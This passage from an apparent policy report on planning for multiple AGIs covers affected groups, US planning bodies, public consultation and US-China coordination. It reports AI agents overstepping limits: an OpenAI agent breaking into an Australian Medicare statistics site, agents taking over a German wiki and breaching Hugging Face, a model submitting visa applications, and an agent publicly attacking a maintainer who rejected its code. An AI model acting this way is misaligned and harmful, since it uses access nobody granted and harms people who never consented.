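Both findings can be true. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. A graduate who trained as a data analyst and now works in a warehouse counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't measure the pay and training she may have lost.

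NPR reports a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after adopting it, though they may have been growing anyway. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 firms in Germany to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told some managers that the work was standardised and others that it required judgement. Those told that it required judgement were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for juniors than for experienced staff. These are only intentions, but they suggest that being junior isn't enough to make someone replaceable, so planners should look at what juniors do in each job.

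Young people entering office work belong on the list of those affected, even though the cause of their trouble finding jobs is in dispute. They didn't choose how firms use AI or where managers work, and they have nobody to object to, whereas a dismissed worker has a contract, possibly a union and often severance pay. Irene Chang, a Georgia Tech graduate interviewed by NPR, had sent about 450 applications and done about 19 interviews without getting an offer. She suspects that AI is part of the reason but has no way to find out.

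### People who never chose to use AI

Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards.

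The following dates come from documents the Australian government released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

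The direct harm seems to have been small. The website holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. But nobody in Australia had agreed to the risk, and nobody there knew about the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

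Volunteers are in a weaker position than governments. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan 2026, *Fortune*). In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free graph-drawing software matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh didn't know who was running the agent, so he couldn't ask them to stop it.

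Banks and hospitals build their own systems on free software, so its maintainers matter to people who have never heard of them. If an agent can wear down or frighten a volunteer maintainer into accepting bad code, the effects could reach all of those organisations. Volunteers have only their spare time to deal with this pressure, while a government can respond to OpenAI with a taskforce and a parliamentary inquiry.

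The three questions suggest a modest first measure. People can't object to something they don't know about, so the developer has to tell them quickly, and each government needs one staffed address to receive such warnings. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome that requirement.

### Citizens whose work and consent nobody needs

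Some losses would involve no break-in and no dismissal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI system ever rebelled. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. States and firms look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles.
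3. Firms and states that keep relying on people fall behind rivals that don't.
4. Money and influence move to organisations that depend on AI, which then shape laws and culture to suit themselves, so people find it harder and harder to reverse the change.

A strike shows how the first two steps connect. Rail workers can win better pay because the trains stop without them. If AI agents could run the railway, the workers would still have the right to strike, but management could ignore a strike.

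The obvious objection is that voters and owners keep legal control. Parliament could still tax the companies, and shareholders could still dismiss a board. If the AI systems follow instructions, voters and owners might even use them to supervise ministers and managers more closely.

Control by shareholders would be good for owners, but it would leave most people with very little, because the richest tenth of American households hold around nine-tenths of the shares that households own.

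Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of what happens to voters when governments can raise money without needing many people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries, those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. Existing institutions seem to matter a great deal, so people in countries where votes aren't counted honestly have less reason for confidence than Norwegians do.

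Even in oil states, though, people keep some power because the government still needs them to carry out its orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A government with an army or police force of obedient machines would not face such refusals.

So the objection refutes the claim that people would inevitably lose their influence, but people's legal rights are safer when they are also needed. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible argument rather than evidence that people are losing influence. Several AGIs with different owners would make it harder for any one of them to take control, but would strengthen the competition in step 3. Planners could track whether the share of tax revenue from wages is falling, whether strikes still win concessions, and how often officials overrule a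 machine's decision.

### Countries without frontier developers

The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI agents, workers in Manila lose their jobs, and the savings go to the bank's owners and customers in America. The Philippine government can't tax those savings, and the workers can't vote in American elections. The industry was still growing in 2025, so this is a risk to prepare for.

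Such countries may also gain more than rich ones, because they have fewer teachers and doctors. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria in 2024, secondary school pupils used an AI tutor after school for six weeks, with teachers in the room. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to pupils who were not offered the tutoring, which is a large effect for such a short programme. This fits with public opinion. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey of 47 countries in which 74% of Nigerian respondents, but only 35% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

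A Nigerian school that comes to depend on a foreign model could lose it if the developer raised its price, closed the service or obeyed an order from its own government. Neither the school nor the Nigerian government would have a say. Rival developers and open models make this less serious because the school could switch to them. If one system dominated, every country except the developer's own would be in the school's position. Planners in Washington or Beijing may count these countries as customers, but a sudden change of supplier could also stop lessons there.

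### Children and people not yet born

Children use AI that adults have chosen for them. At a high school in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without one. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

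A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a success. Parents could object, but they would have seen the same scores. The children might not discover what they had missed until they needed it, perhaps years later.

For people not yet born, the clearest effect is also about learning. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which juniors used to learn. An accountancy firm that stops taking trainees in 2026 saves money immediately, but in 2046 it may have nobody who can tell when the AI's accounts are wrong. Its clients by then will include people not yet born today. This might not matter if AI has become reliable enough to need no checking, but the firm can't know that in 2026.

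Future people can't object to decisions that will affect them, so someone has to do it for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can make recommendations to public bodies, which must follow them or explain why not. The commissioner can't block a decision. This is a weak power, but it at least makes someone responsible for raising the interests of future people.

### The AI systems themselves

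Some people would add AI systems to the list. Most philosophers who discuss this think a system has interests that count in their own right only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Others would also count a system that had lasting goals of its own but no feelings. A chatbot's statement that it is suffering is poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk from the writing of people who do suffer.

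In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that each of the main scientific theories of consciousness would require and checked AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness and no obvious technical barrier to building one. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Jeff Sebo and others concluded that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or strongly goal-directed AI in the near future, and that companies should prepare. Anthropic employs a researcher on AI welfare and has let some of its models end abusive conversations.

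The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case no amount of computing would produce it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that the real danger is systems that merely seem conscious, because people will become attached to them and demand rights for them. He wants companies to avoid building such systems.

Nobody can settle this at present, so it matters how burdensome each precaution would be. Keeping a retired model's weights instead of deleting them is cheap, since storing a two-terabyte file costs roughly $550 a year at ordinary cloud prices. Requiring a hearing by law before anyone shut down a model could be far more burdensome, because officials would lose hours during an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Copies also complicate the weighing of interests. If each of 30,000 copies counted as much as a person,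 one company could outweigh a town by renting more servers. A government could reasonably pay for some research and the cheap precautions, and refuse any that would slow an emergency shutdown.

### A town whose largest employer switches to agents

In an invented town of 30,000 people, an insurer employs 1,000 office staff at an average of $60,000 a year. Over three years it replaces 800 of them with AI agents that cost a tenth as much. Those workers lose $48 million a year in wages. The agents cost $4.8 million a year, so the insurer saves $43.2 million, which goes to shareholders and policyholders who mostly live elsewhere. If the workers had been spending 30% of their pay in the town, local businesses would lose up to $14.4 million a year in sales, though savings and benefits would reduce the loss at first.

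| Part of life | Effect | Who bears it | Who chose it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | The insurer stops hiring, then cuts 800 jobs | Job seekers, then staff, then local shops | The insurer's board | Staff, through a union or a tribunal, but not job seekers |
| Safety | One fault affects thousands of claims | Policyholders everywhere | The board, and the developer that sold the agents | Policyholders, if they notice the fault |
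| Political influence | The insurer no longer needs the town's schools and roads to attract staff | Residents | Nobody in particular | Voters, but their council has lost its bargaining power |
| Public services | Tax revenue falls as more people need help | People who rely on the services, including children | Nobody in particular | Voters, through the council and the national government |
| Personal life | Families lose income, and some move away | Staff and their families | The board, indirectly | Almost nobody |

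The entry for personal life could be the most serious. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Those men worked mainly in industry and lost their jobs in a deep slump, so office staff may do better. The council should still talk to local doctors as well as the job centre.

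If the insurer behaves like the firms in the payroll data, it will stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, so the first people affected will be school leavers and the first sign will be fewer job advertisements. A council that waits for redundancy notices could lose a year or more of time to prepare.

New jobs may come eventually, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that the losses from AI appear first. The new firms may also open in another city, and a 50-year-old claims handler with a mortgage can't easily move there. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose work Brookings points to, estimated that about 6 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt to losing their jobs. Most are women in clerical and administrative jobs. The insurer's staff would probably include many such people. The council can find out by asking staff about their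 ages, savings and qualifications while they still work there, and use the answers to decide who needs retraining and who needs income support.

The table would need to change for each form of arrival. With rival systems, other insurers will also switch to agents, so persuading this board to keep its staff might only delay the job losses. If the insurers all rent copies of one model, a single fault could stop claims across the country, and regulators might want each firm to keep enough trained people to pay urgent claims by hand. An insurer that runs an open model on its own servers has no developer to share the blame. In a patchwork, one company's agent might read the photographs of a damaged car, another's might estimate the repair cost and a third's might refuse the claim. The car's owner would need one named company to answer for all three. If one system dominates, its seller could raise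 its prices after the insurer has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work.

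## Choosing who does the planning

Planning for several AGIs involves work at every level from local government to international diplomacy. The council in the invented town could survey the insurer's staff by itself, but it couldn't extend unemployment benefits, inspect the insurer's AI agents or ask the Chinese government what its developers were about to release. The United States, home to most of the frontier developers, is still arguing about who should do the planning.

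The main candidates to do the planning are a task force that answers to the president, congressional committees, a new agency, and an industry-funded standards body.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Legal power | Permanence | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential task force | Days or weeks | Borrowed from agencies | Only what its members' agencies already have | Until a president loses interest | Depends on who sits on it |
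| Committees of Congress | Months or years | Mostly generalists with small staffs | Can summon witnesses and draft laws | High for standing committees, low for special ones | Members need campaign money |
| New agency | A year or more after a law passes | Can hire specialists, at government pay | Whatever the law grants | Hard to abolish, easier to starve | Good, unless staff expect to work for developers later |
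| Industry-funded standards body | Months, if the companies agree | Can pay what the industry pays | None, unless a law makes membership compulsory | As long as members pay | Poor without a public supervisor |

If one person can set up a planning body in a week, their successor can shut it down just as quickly. Most of the people who understand the models best work for the developers, have worked for them, or would like to.

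### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force in a social media post on 4 October 2026 and named it after his administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other senior figures, who are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

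The White House didn't publish details at first, but reporters obtained the charter. According to Hindustan Times, the Force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether a law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report is due by about 12 February 2027.

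The Force has certainly been quick. It held its first official meeting 11 days after Trump announced it, and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its vice chairs is building a system through which companies can warn the government early about breaches and hacks. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House accord and got dates from them, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out:

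- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These dates are the accord's most concrete result so far. Their order is a little odd because the auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check. The companies also write those standards themselves.

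The Force lacks legal power of its own. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* pointed out that Trump never said what powers it would have. But its members' agencies do have powers, so a company that ignored Clayton would be taking a risk. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, and the Pentagon can stop buying a model. The Justice Department set up a matching task force to organise its own AI cases and serve as its main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

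But none of this is certain to outlast the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force has no durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan's legal point is correct, though both belong to the opposing party. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays a Politico report that several influential Republican senators heard nothing about the Force before the announcement, so it may also struggle to turn its recommendations into law. Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

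The easiest way for the industry to capture a task force is to supply the facts it relies on. At that first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. These may be the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members, according to PC Gamer, include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Larry Ellison of Oracle. If so, Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies signed the accord, would be advising the government on risks that their own products create. David Sacks, whom the White House named as the council's co-chair, is also an outside participant in the Force. According to AIP, he wrote that the council's recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

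None of this proves capture, because a task force on AI needs people from the industry to be well informed. The February report would provide better evidence. If every risk threshold in it matches one that a company had already adopted, or if no developer opposed any of its recommendations, the industry probably decided what it said. A sign of capture by the president's party would be that a company whose chief executive had criticised Trump was treated more harshly than another company that had a similar incident. The public can check for that only if the Force publishes the incidents.

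### Committees in Congress

AI affects commerce, defence, banking, labour, energy and the courts, and Congress has a separate committee for each. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants a select committee, one set up for a particular subject, to bring the work together. Senator Chris Van Hollen would prefer a joint committee with members from both chambers. Others were unenthusiastic, WFTV reported. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from committees like his "makes no sense".

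The House is having the same argument. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, wouldn't rule out a select panel, but some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a side. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided.

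Committee chairs have a decent argument for guarding their territory. The Commerce Committee already has staff who know telecoms law, and it can get a bill to the Senate floor. A new committee would spend its first months hiring, and if it had no power to draft laws, it would still depend on the old committees. In 2007 the House set up a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings but couldn't send bills to the floor. The main climate bill went through another committee, and Republicans closed the select committee in January 2011 after winning the House.

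But scattering responsibility also causes problems. The 9/11 Commission found that the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. An AI agency in that position would spend much of its time testifying. The present arrangements have not achieved much either. Schumer's bipartisan working group on AI recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe. Hickenlooper now says there is "a perception that we haven't done anything."

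The closest precedent for Van Hollen's idea is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with the unusual power to draft laws for both chambers. Its members became experts on nuclear power but also promoters of it, and because almost all nuclear matters went through them, nobody else in Congress was in a position to object. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A joint committee on AI would be easier for a planner to work with, but also easier for the industry to win over, since lobbyists would need to persuade only about twenty people.

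More than 50 advocacy groups have tried to prevent this by asking Schumer and Jeffries to pick chairs who would pass three tests. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, a chair should support binding rules, refuse to let federal law override stronger state laws, and turn down money from the industry's political action committees. Only the last test is about independence, since a senator could honestly think that fifty different state laws are a mess. It's also the one that outsiders can verify from campaign records.

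The AI models that staff consult can also influence planning. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays a report that a member of Jeffries' staff built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's Claude. After a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the program advised Jeffries to pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and to avoid echoing the researcher, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was involved in the advice, and a cautious human aide might have given the same advice. But a committee planning for AGI should at least record which models its staff consult.

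The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen members from both parties. Its members plan to quickly look into the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. This is useful and doesn't take jurisdiction away from any committee, but a caucus can't compel a company to hand over its logs.

### A new agency

Unlike the others, an agency established by its own law could employ inspectors for decades, demand documents and keep the plan up to date between elections. But it would be slow to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, after a financial crisis had already convinced most people it was needed, and the bureau opened a year later. For an AI agency, Congress would first have to pass the law, probably over a veto.

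The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics thought it was much more eager to promote than to regulate. Congress split it in two in 1974. A planner should be wary of any AI agency whose founding law requires it both to keep the country in the lead and to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

The other problem is that an agency may rely on the companies for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of Boeing's own aircraft, including the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had a sensible reason for the arrangement, since Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. AI companies have the same advantage, so an agency could end up with the same arrangement without anyone intending it. The warning signs would be inspectors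 paid by a developer, or senior staff who regularly leave for jobs at the companies they inspected.

A president can also halt most of a permanent agency's work while the law that created it remains in force. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer bureau's staff to stop almost all of their work. A hostile president can leave posts empty or dismiss members of the other party, as Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Still, a later president can revive an agency that still exists in law much faster than Congress can create a new one.

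### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA works like this:

1. The law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join.
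2. FINRA writes rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve them.
3. Members pay for FINRA's staff through fees.
4. FINRA examines the firms and can fine or expel them, and they can appeal to the SEC.

This has advantages for AI. The body could pay specialists far more than a government can, and it could amend a testing standard in weeks. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A standards body could fix this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself. Clayton might well be sympathetic, since he used to chair the SEC and has cited financial regulators' methods as an example for AI.

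The comparison has a serious weakness because the new body would have so few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk annoying any one of them. Only six companies signed the accord. If each paid a sixth of the budget, the body would lose almost 17% of its income and a good deal of its credibility when one left. Compulsory membership would prevent that, but it would require a law, and the body would then not be much faster to set up than an agency.

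The body would also need a government supervisor, for legal as well as practical reasons. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation can't have the final say over who may do business.

The body's effectiveness would also depend on what it was allowed to examine. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud from an investment-advice business that FINRA didn't supervise. An AI body that examined only released products would have a similar gap, and would have missed the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare. A body made up of frontier developers would probably not monitor a patchwork AGI made of agents from small companies outside its membership.

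If the members had captured the body, its standards would describe what all of them already do. An outsider could check for this by counting how often a new standard forced at least one member to change something, and how often the body delayed a release. Party politics would be less of a danger, though a president could pressure the supervisor to approve or block particular rules.

### Dividing the work

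No single body on this list should have the whole job. The Force already exists, so it makes sense to use it for what it does well, which is bringing agency heads together and getting dates from companies. A standards body could write the technical tests. Congress has to decide how much risk the public should bear, or delegate that decision to an agency by law.

Somebody also has to maintain the plan, which lists who does what, which events trigger it and how long each measure takes to prepare. This work is dull, needs perhaps thirty people and requires no power over companies, so Congress could give it to a small permanent office without first agreeing on regulation. This step will have failed if the Force's report comes out in February and nobody is responsible for its recommendations in March.

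Smaller countries can do much the same with fewer bodies, but they still have to consider independence, because a ministry whose only AI expert is on loan from a developer is almost completely captured.

### Asking the public

Trump said that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Most of these are organised groups, but people like the graduate who can't find office work have no such group. One way to reach them is to pick people at random.

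In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members meet over several weekends to question experts, debate and vote on recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, a step politicians had avoided for decades. About 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

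France had a worse experience. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly can leave people more cynical if there is no agreed process for turning its proposals into decisions.

A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is closer to a survey. A random sample of people answers questions, spends a day or a weekend in small groups with balanced briefing papers and access to experts, and then answers the same questions again. The organisers report how opinions changed and don't ask the group to agree. In the late 1990s Texan electricity companies ran a series of these polls, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52%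 to 84%. The polls were only one of the reasons Texas later became the leading state for wind power.

In 2023, Meta commissioned Stanford University to run a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Sponsoring such polls could allow the industry to capture public consultation too, because a sponsor that can choose the questions doesn't have to rig the votes. In a forum on how a chatbot should behave, for example, participants don't discuss whether the company should build the next one.

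Neither method is useful in an emergency, because recruiting a random sample takes weeks. They are much better suited to questions people can settle in advance, such as how large a yearly risk of a hospital shutdown the public will accept, and in return for what. The Cambridge residents who studied gene splicing in 1976 considered such a question.

### Agents that stand in for residents

Assemblies are slow and reach few people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI agents to reach many more. An agent interviews a person about a policy and then represents that person in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round under an alias, and a separate agent, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy during the discussion. A resident could take part in dozens of consultations this way. The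 agents might also be able to discuss confidential information that a company or government can't show to the public.

The researchers first tried this with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated people agreed as soon as they could, unlike real people. So the researchers changed the task to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

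The measure of a person's influence was how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. Suppose someone wants to split the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gives each 25 percent. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

Across 5,947 of these discussions, simulated people got more of what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences as numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories.

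A government could deal with some of this fairly easily by capping the length of messages, rotating the order and giving everyone the same model. It would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn. People who know these tricks would get more say, and they probably wouldn't be representative of the population.

Then 746 real people tried three versions. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They liked direct discussion best and the single model least. The agents closed 68% of the gap between those two in satisfaction and 82% in fairness.

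Those numbers are encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because each person in the "direct" version talked with four AI agents playing other people. Nobody has shown that agents come 68% of the way to a real citizens' assembly, where people from different backgrounds argue with each other. Participants also changed their views less when an agent spoke for them, and changing people's views through argument is much of the reason to deliberate. People can also find a process fair even when it produces a bad policy.

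Everyone who worked on the proposal is affiliated with Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. Since the choice of model affected who got their way, a government that used the method should have someone independent choose the model and run the discussions. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious exploration, with agents amplifying what people say rather than replacing them. The method might work well as a first round to find out what thousands of residents care about. A randomly chosen group of actual residents could then make the recommendations.

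### Planning between countries

Even if all of this goes well in one country, its people could still be exposed to another country's AGI. If there were only one AGI, other governments could concentrate on its owner. With several AGIs from several states, each government needs to know what the others will do when something goes wrong.

The most urgent case is the United States and China. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

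A channel and a meeting could prevent a disaster, even though they fall far short of an agreement about what either country's developers may do. Suppose a swarm of American agents got into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an attack, and a call from Washington explaining the accident could change their decision.

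But someone has to answer when the other side makes contact. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart, and China declined the call. Even in Australia, a friendly country, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed at first. A fairly practical test of the dialogue is therefore whether each side has a named office staffed overnight, has exchanged a practice message, and eventually tells the other about a real incident before a newspaper reports it.

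In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies with a wider membership, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, which governments discuss at the Dialogue. The first dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The panel can't prescribe policies in its reports, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

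Even so, the panel could be valuable to a country with no frontier developer. The Philippine labour ministry can't test every new model, and it has little reason to trust the companies selling them. But the panel has no right to inspect anything, so it will know least about unreleased models, and the first AGI is likely to be one of those. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

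The Millennium Project, an international network of people who study the future, wants to go much further. Its director, Jerome Glenn, chaired an expert panel that reported in May 2025 to a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. The panel asked for a special session of the assembly on AGI and made four proposals:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warning;
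- an international system for certifying that an AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements;
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

International plans suit a world with several AGIs better than most national plans do, since a certificate that many countries recognise would save each of them from testing every system. An international observatory also looks low-regret. An international AGI agency, however, might open too late. Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. An AGI agency proposed now and negotiated at that speed would open in the summer of 2030, a few months before the date by which Metaculus forecasters see an even chance of general AI. The governments with the most advanced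 developers would also have to agree to let it in.

They might prefer a small agreement among themselves. It would be quicker to reach and would cover most of the dangerous systems, but everyone else would have to live with terms they had no part in setting.

### Whether it is safer to lead

A government's interest in any of these agreements depends on what it thinks it is planning for. The Force's stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in AI. Clayton has defended this as a safety policy, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries.

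There are good arguments for this view. A country with a lead can stop for a few months to fix a dangerous model without falling behind its rival. Other countries also tend to adopt the leader's technical standards. If only one government restrains its developers, the first AGI may belong to the country least worried about the risks. And many people would reasonably prefer a democracy to have the most powerful AI, particularly if the alternative is a government that already uses AI to watch its own citizens.

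In April 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy called Rideout that puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race. To compare the two approaches, suppose that racing gives the United States an 80% chance of getting AGI first, with a 15% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, and that caution lowers those figures to 60% and 5%. If an American lead scores 100 and a disaster scores 0, which approach scores higher depends on the score given to China getting AGI first without a disaster.

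| Score for a Chinese lead | Expected score if racing | Expected score if cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| 50 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| 80 | 81.6 | 87.4 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why intelligent people disagree. Someone should want to race if they think a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as ruin, and to be careful if they think it would be unpleasant but tolerable.

The prospect of several AGIs supports caution here. If China stays about seven months behind, it will get an AGI soon after losing the race, and a short lead is worth much less than a permanent one. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Runaway recursive self-improvement would make winning more valuable, but it would also leave the winner less time to notice a mistake, so it would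 probably raise the risk of disaster too.

The calculation also assumes that American caution reduces the danger even if nobody else is careful. If China raced anyway and the risk stayed at 15%, the cautious score in the middle row would fall from 76 to 68, well below the score for racing. Some of the danger comes from a country's own systems, as it did at Hugging Face, and a government can reduce that part on its own. To reduce the rest, it needs its rivals to be careful too, and a way to check that they are.

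## Testing plans with exercises and warning signs

Governments find faults in their flood and pandemic plans by rehearsing them, and they can do the same with plans for AGI. A plan can name the right offices and laws and still fail because the official who has to sign the order is travelling and can't be reached. Governments also need to agree in advance on what would make them act, because people will disagree about whether a crisis has started.

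### How a "day after AGI" exercise runs

RAND calls its rehearsals "day after AGI" exercises. Rich Girven, who works on them, wrote that the team had completed 52 exercises, using nine scenarios, by the time it published its first report in 2025. RAND uses the exercises to find out what governments should prepare and doesn't offer the scenarios as forecasts.

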